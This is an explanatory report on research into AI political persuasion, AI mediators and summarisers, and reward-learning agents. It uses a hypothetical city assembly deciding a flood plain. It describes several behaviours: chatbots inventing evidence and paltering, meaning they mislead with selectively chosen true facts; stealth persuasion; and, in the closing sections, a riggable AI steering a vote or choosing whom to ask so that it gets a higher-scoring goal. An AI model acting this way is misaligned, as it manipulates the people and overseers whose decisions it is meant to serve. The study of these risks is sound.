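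Talking with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained.

Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a model to predict how far each reply would move a person, and had the chatbot send the best of at least 12 candidates. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, close to that of one version of GPT-4o. A city therefore can't assume that a small, cheap AI adviser will be unpersuasive.

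Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average, so a rule against using members' personal data would protect their privacy but do little to limit the AI's influence on their votes.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes similar experiments run before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to AEI, an American think tank. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved more than two points towards him, Smithsonian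 magazine reports.

People also changed how they said they would vote. The table compares people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's, and shows how many more in the first group, in percentage points, said they would vote for that candidate.

| Election | Candidate | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 |
| | Trump | 2.2 |
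| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 |
| | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

In the United States, a chatbot that supported someone's own candidate also raised their stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points. It had no clear effect on turnout among the other candidate's supporters, so a persuader could gain votes by talking mostly to people who already agree with it.

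The same researchers tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, which is closer to the flood-plain decision because voters can't rely on a candidate or party label. Lin and colleagues describe the effects as large, and Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Can Shift Voter Preferences* puts them at close to 10 to 15 points. Similarly, the wording experiments had the biggest effects on questions people had hardly thought about.

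### AI against champion debaters

A chatbot's persuasive effect is easier to judge when compared with that of human campaigners. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

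*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against tougher opponents. Across 18,978 text conversations, 6,923 people talked to an AI or a human without being told which. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the policies they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. Among people who began opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

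The canvassers and the AI also tried to raise money for Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had collected for until 2023. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p and talking to the AI raised it by 21p.

Coaching helped the debaters very little. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect grew by 1 point, which could be due to chance.

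A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

### Information density

The number of checkable claims in a conversation, called its information density, strongly predicts how persuasive it is. In the debating study, it accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, human and AI. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling models to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their experiences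 as skilled canvassers do, worked less well than telling them only to be persuasive.

Those are mostly correlations, and the results of experiments that removed facts or words are more mixed. In Canada, the pro-Poilievre chatbot raised his stated vote by 7.2 points over the conversation, but by only 2.5 when it had to avoid facts. The same restriction made no clear difference to Carney's vote or to votes in Poland. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how AI talks people out of conspiracy theories, found that removing facts weakened the effect, but halving the length did not detectably weaken it. The debating study both cut the AI's messages by about four-fifths and slowed them down, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of speed. Facts clearly help, but it is less certain that using more words does.

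Packing in more claims also makes a model less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of all claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, they rated 62% as accurate when it was told to use information and 78% when it was given other instructions. The false claims may be a by-product of making more claims, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

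People rarely notice when a persuader makes false claims. In the debating study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether people thought their partner had lied (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). So if forty residents find a briefing informative, that is weak evidence that it is true.

### Where the effect disappears

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

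Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Kalla's explanation is that a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. An economic policy is unlikely to come up often when someone is asking for recipes or help with a letter. Over the eight weeks, the chatbot may have spent only a few minutes on hidden persuasion. If so, the result reflects how few chances it had to persuade more than whether hidden persuasion works.

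Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and finds none. In one campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters, which CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) covered, only 1.7% of the people contacted replied, and 10% to 20% of those kept talking for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would lead to 170 to 340 long conversations. If one in ten of those changed a vote, the campaign would gain 17 to 34 votes. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*, reports even less interest, with 73 out of 8,000 people willing to talk politics with an AI.

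Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, and that polls in key races then underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weaker evidence, because polls miss for many reasons and a generated advertisement is not a conversation. But the reply rates support Tadepalli's main argument that experiments measure "easy-mode persuasion", with subjects who have signed up to pay attention.

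Simon agrees that attention is the bottleneck, and cites an estimate that once a campaign has paid to reach people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. This saving would not transform an election.

Persuasive effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed people from the debating study, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero.

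### An adviser people have agreed to hear

These limits would protect an assembly much less than they protect an electorate. This is an inference, because none of these experiments took place in an assembly. But members of the flood-plain assembly have given up three weekends to think about one question, and the city has told them to put their queries to the AI, so it doesn't need to win their attention. If they vote on the last afternoon, its influence also won't have ten months to fade.

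If one conversation raised support for building by 21 percentage points, as Kalla's open conversation did for one side of an economic policy, about 8 of the 40 votes would change. That estimate is probably too high for an adviser that only leans one way, because the AI in these experiments was told to persuade and nobody argued back. Assembly members also hear from each other and from human experts. In the debating study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

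On the other hand, an official adviser would have the attention that Kalla's open persuader had, and its advocacy could be as hard to notice as the stealth chatbot's. People who know that someone is trying to persuade them may be more careful, but members who believe that the city's AI is neutral get no warning. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. One version of the notice quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including an instruction to hide its purpose. However, *Just the Facts* found no detectable difference when the AI announced that it meant to persuade, so the value of a warning is uncertain.

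The city's endorsement could also make them trust the AI more. In the conspiracy experiments described below, an AI changed people's beliefs more if they already had more trust in AI, whichever side it argued for.

A citywide referendum lies somewhere between the assembly and an ordinary campaign. Most voters would never open the official adviser, but those who did would come to it with a question. If a fifth of voters used it and their support for the plan rose by 5 percentage points, overall support would rise by 1 point, and Virginia's vote on congressional districts was about that close.

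### Does the truth have an advantage?

A city might try to limit its adviser's influence by ordering it to say only what is accurate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction as part of four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

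When the researchers allowed ordinary GPT-4o to lie, it raised belief in a theory by 11.9 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. That difference could easily be chance, so the truth had no clear advantage on average. But it did produce more large changes of mind. With a version of the model stripped of its safeguards, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Yet people rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and said they learned more new information from it.

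The researchers then told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.55 points, while its effect against them hardly changed. The share of plainly false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 23% to 6%.

By a rough calculation, a little under half of that fall came from conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory it was assigned. This happened in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote one, and the model often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief dropped by 14.4 points in those conversations. Where the model did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as before.

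An instruction to be accurate would probably do less to limit persuasion in the flood plain case. A model that sticks to the facts will have trouble arguing that the moon landing was faked, because that claim is false. "The city should build here" isn't false in that way, so the model could follow the instruction without refusing or changing sides, and it could make plenty of true points in favor of housing.

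Developers' choices also affect how a model persuades. In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. Someone writing rules for a city's AI adviser would want to know whether its model tends to follow such orders or resist them.

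Even models told to be truthful may be more accurate on one side of a question. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai trace such errors to imbalances in the models' information. A model trained on more text about wetlands than about local housing might make similar errors about the flood plain without favouring either side.

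### Misleading people with true statements

GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories with mostly accurate claims even when it was free to lie, although more than 80% of the claims made by Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were false. When GPT-4o was told to be truthful, belief in the theories still rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The AI can pick out suggestive facts, omit their context, or put two true claims side by side so that they imply something false.

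Members could read in a briefing on the flood plain that the river has not reached the site since 2004, that the embankment meets the national standard, and that insurers cover every house on the next street. A fact-checker could confirm each of these claims even if the site were dangerous. Perhaps there has been no severe storm since 2004, the standard is older than the latest rainfall forecasts, and the insurers depend on a public scheme that excludes new homes.

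In the conspiracy experiments, after a second conversation rebutted the claims the AI had made up, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. A corrector would have much less to rebut in a briefing with no false claims. Sceptical members could try to infer what the AI had left out, as in the surveyor's grade example, but only if they knew what the AI had found.

A briefing can also mislead by giving more facts for one side. Suppose there are twelve good facts on each side, and the AI gives members all twelve for building but only four for restoring the wetland. If each claim moves opinion by 0.3 points, as the 2025 experiments suggest, and claims on opposite sides cancel out, the eight extra facts move average agreement by 2.4 points. The true figure could be quite different, since the 0.3-point estimate comes from conversations in which the AI argued for only one side. An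 AI with no preference could produce the same imbalance. If members ask mostly about rents, an adviser that answers every question fully will give them mostly facts about rents.

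## Do AI mediators and summarisers change what groups decide?

An AI mediator may write the group's conclusion itself, whereas an AI that argues with members one at a time leaves that to them. If the flood-plain assembly ends with a vote on a page that the AI drafted from members' comments, the AI has chosen what goes on the page, even though every member is free to reject it.

### The Habermas Machine

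Much of the research on this starts from the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind built to draft group statements for members to endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom its designers credit with the idea that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

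The groups usually had five members. Each member spent five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many candidate statements, and a second model used each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank them. The system counted these predicted rankings like ballots in a ranked-choice election. Its counting rule stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, so dividing "build" into "build houses" and "build a business park" wouldn't have made building lose under this rule.

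Members ranked the system's statements and wrote private criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to draft revised statements, which members also ranked. They then chose between the original winner and the top-ranked revision. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. In each group, one member picked at random acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. These mediators had some training but weren't professionals. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

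The machine also brought opinions closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of the question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. After mediation, the score rose by about 8 points on average, which is roughly one net change of side for every 25 people. Agreement didn't change in groups where people only read and rated each other's opinions, so the drafting seems to matter, not just exposure to other views. Who does the drafting may not matter much, since opinions converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

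Minorities were fairly well represented in the statements. Tessler and colleagues placed each opinion and statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree" and calculated how much weight the statement gave to each side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, presumably because the minority had more to criticise. Members' own opinions tended to move towards the majority, so a minority view could gain weight in the statement while losing support in the group. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

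The closest thing to the flood-plain assembly was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population. All its groups discussed the same nine questions with the machine. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population from 60% to 75%, but opinions on Brexit didn't change.

An AI steering people towards easier asylum would aim for that result, so it matters whether the machine caused it. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards "agree" when more of the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because their estimate of 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07, leaves room for a modest effect. The test also compares groups with one another, so it could not detect a lean that was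 equally strong in every group. No groups in the assembly discussed the questions without the machine, so people may have changed their minds about asylum simply because they spent time thinking about it.

### What the critics object to

In May 2025 *Science* published "AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes", a letter by the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argued that participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, and that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method. If so, some of the endorsement came from the system's reputation rather than the content of its statements. A critique in Communications of the ACM adds that the study never measured how participants' attitudes to each other changed, so the system may only have found wording that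 everyone could accept.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández makes a broader case against the design. Participants in the experiments had no control over the agenda, because a language model generated the questions from examples the researchers had written, and the researchers removed any questions they thought might provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández concedes that this way of choosing questions isn't strictly part of the tool, which a group could use on its own questions.

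The objection to private participation is harder to answer. Members write to the machine and never to each other, so nobody has to defend a view to someone who disagrees. Private participation also makes steering hard to notice, because only the machine receives all the opinions. In an ordinary meeting, everyone hears the same remarks and can complain about a bad summary. But if the machine's statement leaves out one member's strong argument about drainage, the others will never know, and that member may assume that nobody else found it convincing.

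Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine treats agreement as the necessary end of deliberation, whereas Habermas required only that people be open to reaching it. Vagueness also makes agreement easier, which is a problem when an AI has to carry out the result. All forty members might endorse "build only where it is safe, and protect the wetland where possible". The AI would then have to decide what counts as safe and what is possible. It could defer perfectly to the statement and still choose almost everything about the plan.

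Several of the machine's designers worked on *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, which answers some of these objections, although it was first presented a month before the letter appeared and doesn't mention these critics. A group statement can record where members agree and where they disagree. The machine's outputs are proposals, which people can criticise and reject, and the designers don't intend it to make binding policy. They also suggest showing members the predicted rankings, so that members can correct the machine when it has misread them. The designers fear that people will distrust an algorithm even when it works well, which is nearly the opposite of Cohen and Kugelberg's worry. But they recommend explaining clearly how the system works, which would also help with too much trust.

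The paper acknowledges two weaknesses that matter for steering. The model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, in which case the simulated election miscounts their votes. The system also did not ensure that the candidate statements covered the range of members' views; it only avoided proposing identical statements. A fair election can't make up for a slanted list of candidates, which is a long-known problem in agenda setting, and members here don't see the statements that lost the simulated vote.

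### Real money and five minutes of discussion

The Habermas Machine's groups endorsed statements but didn't decide anything. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, decided how to divide a donation budget among charities. The researchers paid out $7,200 according to the results.

Each group went through three rounds, with three different charities in each. Members first divided the budget privately, then discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, then divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final payout, so members had a reason to seek agreement. The first study, with 204 people, compared three AI models as facilitators. The second, with 675, compared an AI that mainly summarised, an AI that watched for problems such as premature agreement and asked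 about them, and no facilitator. Every group had each of these arrangements once, in random order.

Neither AI facilitator significantly improved agreement. Agreement had little room to improve, since the median group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. The facilitators did change where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the questioning AI than with no AI, and 3.8 points less with the summarising AI.

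A charity in a group of three gets a third of the budget on average, so a loss of 5.5 percentage points is about a sixth of its usual share. If the questioning AI had facilitated every discussion in the second study, the charity would have lost roughly $115 of the $6,281 the study paid out. Nobody had told the AI to disfavour the charity, and anyone who looked only at the agreement scores would have concluded that the AI made no difference.

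Parisi and colleagues suggest, based on the transcripts, that the facilitators shifted allocations by repeating members' proposals. If one member suggests an unusual split and the AI includes it in a recap, the split becomes a reference point for later discussion and perhaps seems more respectable. Shifts were larger for charities on which people's allocations varied more, which fits this account. In the flood-plain assembly, three members might propose about 100 homes and a fourth 400. An AI that reports "proposals so far range from 100 to 400" would be accurate and complete, but it would also make 250 look like the middle.

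This can't be the whole explanation, though. Repeating unusual proposals would raise the amount in some groups and lower it in others, so the average wouldn't change unless the unusual proposals were mostly high or mostly low. Perhaps a few people wanted to give the Global Fund for Women nothing, but Parisi and colleagues don't establish this. The AI may also have had a bias of its own.

Parisi and colleagues describe their analysis of steering as exploratory, meaning that they hadn't planned the study around it. Testing nine charities with two facilitators gave 18 chances of a fluke, but the reported p-value, below 0.001, is small enough to remain significant after correcting for that. The evidence would be weaker if the test counted a group's three members separately, because their discussion had just brought them close to agreement. They also report that one model raised an animal welfare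 charity's share in the first study, but every group in that study had a facilitator, so the comparison depends on groups from elsewhere.

Neither study had a human facilitator. A person who recapped the discussion would probably repeat unusual proposals too, so these results don't show that an AI steers more than a human would.

Participants preferred the discussions with an AI, and many said this was because it made the group more inclusive. The other measurements don't support that reason. After each round, participants rated whether they had felt heard, averaging 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either AI. The imbalance between talkative and quiet members hardly changed. Members took slightly fewer turns when an AI was present, and the summarising AI wrote 186 words per discussion, more than the three people combined.

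People's approval of a process is therefore poor evidence that nobody steered it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with 181 people, some of whom used an AI-built display of other participants' views and experiences. Using the display made decisions seem more legitimate, even though everyone in the experiment saw decisions go against their stated preferences. A city running a fair process would want this effect, but it would be equally useful to an AI that had steered the vote.

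### An AI that only asks questions

An AI can also help people prepare for a discussion without drafting or summarising anything. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they actually knew, and how someone on the other side might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

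Discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher after the chatbot than after the video on an index of giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed. Writing alone didn't detectably help. The same AI model ran the reflective chats and graded the discussions, which is a slight concern, although Li and colleagues checked its grades against another model and against human readings of 108 messages.

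The chatbot led people to change their answers sooner, but Li and colleagues found no evidence that it changed where they ended up. Right after the reflection stage, 30% of the chatbot users had changed their answer on a seven-point scale, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. The video group caught up during the discussion. By the end, both groups had moved about three-quarters of a point on average, and the direction of movement didn't differ between them.

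This is the best evidence so far that an AI can take part in a deliberation without steering it. But the chatbot was instructed to be strictly neutral, and it supplied no facts, telling people who asked for them to look them up. The city's AI would be under pressure to supply facts, because members who ask how often the river floods will want an answer.

### Summaries of thousands of opinions

A consultation with thousands of replies has to rely on summaries, which most respondents never check. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models write such summaries. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions, then rated AI summaries on how well they represented their views, among other criteria. The researchers used these ratings to train a smaller model, which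 scored the summaries from all 18 models. The summaries systematically under-represented minority positions.

The judge's scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. Even so, they only moderately predict how a person would rate any one summary.

The Habermas Machine treated minorities more generously, but its task was quite different. Its designers trained it to win the approval of each member of a small group, and it gave minorities extra weight only after they had criticised the first draft. A summariser of 3,000 replies usually gets no criticism from the people who wrote them.

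Under-representing a minority can change a decision even when the majority's opinion is clear. Suppose 150 of 3,000 replies about the flood plain come from households just downstream, which would take the displaced water. Half a sentence in the summary would be roughly in proportion to their 5% of the replies. But only these households object to the displaced water, and if the summary drops their objection, officials may approve a plan they would otherwise have changed.

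### What editing does to a text

Many people now ask an AI to improve their writing before anyone else reads it. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured how this affects the opinions expressed. They gave nine models human-written arguments and social media posts on 13 contested topics, asked for a finished or improved post, and explicitly told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. They then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

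The models moved the texts in consistent directions. Google's Gemma 3 shifted posts significantly on every topic in the main test, towards "in favour" on all except atheism. This result excludes edits that switched a post's side, which a writer would probably notice and reject. Models from different companies had largely similar biases, so a city whose residents used several of them couldn't count on the biases cancelling out.

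A model's stated opinion doesn't reliably predict how it will edit. Across models and topics, the correlation between stated opinion and editing bias was 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to shift posts against it when editing.

A platform can also create a bias through the instructions it gives its AI. The social network X has a button that asks its AI model, Grok, to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the published instructions for this feature on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. On the supporting posts, 35% of Grok's explanatory claims took the post's side, compared with more than half on the opposing posts. The researchers then removed the instructions one at a time and traced the difference to a line that asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the bias was no longer statistically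 significant. The line doesn't mention abortion, so someone checking a city's AI instructions for political slant could easily approve a similar one.

Tsirtsis and colleagues measured only the texts and didn't test whether reading the edited posts changed anyone's mind. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that did ask people about their views. One person in a divisive online conversation was given an AI that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly and both became more willing to let opponents speak, but their positions on the policy didn't change. The experiment tested the effect of a single conversation, though, and a small bias might matter more across thousands of them.

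### From one edit to a whole network

Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of what would happen then. It extends Friedkin and Johnsen's standard model of social influence, in which everyone has an innate opinion and keeps updating their current opinion by averaging the innate one with what they hear from others. In the extended model, an AI edits what they hear.

Suppose everyone starts with an opinion of 0.5 about building on the flood plain, exactly neutral. In each round, they give a weight of 0.2 to that innate opinion and 0.8 to what they read. The AI keeps 0.9 of each opinion and pulls the rest towards 0.7, so an opinion *x* comes out as

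0.9*x* + 0.1 × 0.7.

A post written by someone at 0.5 therefore reads as 0.52, and a single edit shifts it by 0.02.

That shift doesn't stay the same size, because people who have read the edited posts write their next posts from a slightly higher opinion, and the AI edits those as well. Let *s* be the total shift in everyone's opinion once it has stopped changing. The AI passes on 0.9 of that shift and adds its own 0.02, so what people read is 0.9*s* + 0.02 above neutral. They give this a weight of 0.8, which means that

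*s* = 0.8 × (0.9*s* + 0.02).

Collecting the terms gives 0.28*s* = 0.016, so *s* ≈ 0.057. Everyone ends at about 0.557, nearly three times as far from neutral as a single edit would take them. Most of the shift happens early, reaching 0.016 after one round, 0.036 after three and 0.055 after ten.

In general, if people give a weight of λ to their innate opinions and the AI keeps a fraction *m* of each opinion, the final shift is the shift from one edit multiplied by

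(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)).

With *m* at 0.9, this is more than 1 only if λ is below about 0.47. If people are more stubborn than that, the final shift is smaller than the one in the edited text. People who gave no weight to their innate opinions would end up at 0.7 wherever they started.

Tsirtsis and colleagues proved the general result for populations in which everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive. They also simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with the editing biases they had measured in Gemma 3. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The network and editing biases come from real data, but the researchers assumed how people respond, including that readers take every edited post as its author's true opinion and that authors never notice that the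 AI has changed what they meant.

How much this would matter in a vote depends heavily on how much people listen to each other. Suppose the 40 members' innate opinions are evenly spaced from 0.2 to 0.8, everyone reads everyone else's posts, and those who end above 0.5 vote to build. Without the AI, 20 vote to build. With the AI and the weights used above, 39 do. Listening to each other brings the members' opinions close to 0.5, so a small push from the AI is enough to move almost all of them above it. If the weights are reversed, so that members give 0.8 to their innate opinions and 0.2 to what they read, the AI doesn't change any votes.

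The measured results look more like the stubborn case. People in the Habermas Machine experiments said their view hadn't changed in about 60% of rounds. In Li and colleagues' groups, discussion narrowed the gap between the most opposed members by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. But those people talked for a few minutes. Members of an assembly might spend three weekends reading each other's AI-edited comments, and a city's residents might do so for years.

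## Would an AI that learns its goal from a vote have a reason to steer it?

An AI can shift residents' opinions by editing their posts without gaining anything, but it may have something to gain if it takes its goal from their vote. Suppose the city scores its AI on how well it carries out the assembly's decision. If the assembly chooses houses, the AI can finish 600 of them on schedule and score 10. If the assembly chooses restoration, the score depends on whether the reeds take root and the otters come back, and the most the AI can expect is 1.

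The AI has a reason to get the assembly to choose houses even if it has no view about housing, because it picks actions that lead to high scores. Each extra percentage point of probability that the assembly says "build" adds (10 − 1)/100 = 0.09 to the AI's expected score. A briefing that raises the probability from 45% to 60% therefore adds 1.35, which is more than the AI could score by restoring the whole wetland.

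Making both results worth the same would remove this reason to steer. But someone would have to decide how many otters are worth 600 homes, and decide again whenever building costs changed.

### How an agent learns a goal

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that are still learning their goal while they act. A history here is the full sequence of an agent's actions and the observations that follow them. A reward function represents a goal by giving every complete history a score. A learning process uses a history *h* to assign a probability to each candidate reward function *R*, written P(*R* | *h*). If the flood-plain AI's history is "asked the assembly, heard 'build'", the learning process gives the goal of building a probability of 1.

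Steering can enter because histories include the agent's own actions. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the state of the world settles the goal and the history serves only as evidence about that state. In symbols, with *w* standing for a possible state of the world,

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *w*) × P(*w* | *h*),

where the sum runs over all possible states. The agent's actions affect what it finds out about *w*, but they have no place in P(*R* | *w*).

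A weaker condition is that the agent can't change the result on average. A process is unriggable if the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by how likely the agent is to end up with each, stays the same whatever the agent plans to do next. This must hold at every point in the history; otherwise the process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes still let the agent influence which reward function it ends up with.

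### An assembly or an online panel

In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker, which is worth 10, or a doctor, which is worth 1. The city's AI could be in the same position if it is allowed to ask either the assembly or an online panel, and the first answer determines its goal.

If the two bodies always agree, and are equally likely to choose building or restoring, the AI expects (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 from asking either. It can learn the answer by asking but can't choose it, so the process is uninfluenceable.

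Now suppose each body is equally likely to say "build" or "restore", independently of the other. The AI still expects 5.5 from asking either, so the process is unriggable. But in a quarter of cases, the assembly would say "build" and the panel "restore". The AI will then build if it asks the assembly and restore if it asks the panel. No rule based only on facts about the city could produce both results, so the AI can influence its goal.

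The AI has no reason to use that influence to get houses, but it may choose which body to ask based on convenience. Armstrong and colleagues ran a version of the parent example on a small grid, where an agent had to walk to a parent to ask and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The father was closer, so the agent learned to ask him. Its average reward was 5.2 when measured by the goal it learned, but 2.45 when measured by the mother's answer, which the researchers treated as correct. Similarly, an AI might ask the panel because the panel replies by the evening. If the city considers the assembly's answer the correct one, the AI will pursue the wrong goal half the time.

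In the third case, the AI knows that the two bodies disagree. If the assembly will say "build" and the panel "restore", the AI gets 10 by asking the assembly and 1 by asking the panel, so it asks the assembly and faithfully obeys the answer. This process is riggable. Armstrong and colleagues say it isn't really learning, because the AI chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask, just as a child who knows what each parent will say can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

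The AI can have a reason to steer the vote without being certain of the answers. If the assembly has a 60% chance of saying "build" and the panel a 45% chance, asking the assembly is worth 6.4 and asking the panel is worth 5.05. The same calculation applies when the AI chooses between two briefings for one assembly, or two dates for one vote.

### Certain losses and unasked questions

A riggable learner may accept a loss that it could have avoided under every goal it might end up with. Suppose asking the assembly delays the work and lowers the AI's score by 1 point whichever goal it gets. An AI that knows the assembly will say "build" and the panel "restore" still asks the assembly, because it then scores 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 if it asks the panel. Yet asking the assembly is worse under both goals, since the delay lowers the score from 10 to 9 for building and from 1 to 0 for restoring.

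Armstrong and colleagues proved that an unriggable learner that maximises its expected score never makes such a sacrifice. They also proved that for any riggable process, the scores attached to its goals can be reassigned so that the learner would make one. So a riggable AI won't necessarily waste the city's money in this way, but its learning process doesn't prevent it from doing so.

A riggable learner may also avoid asking about its goal. In another grid experiment, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until it asked, the learning process treated the two goals as equally likely, so the agent could head straight for the banker's money and expect a score of 4.9. Asking would have reduced that to less than 1. The agent never asked, and it scored −0.1 on the correct goal.

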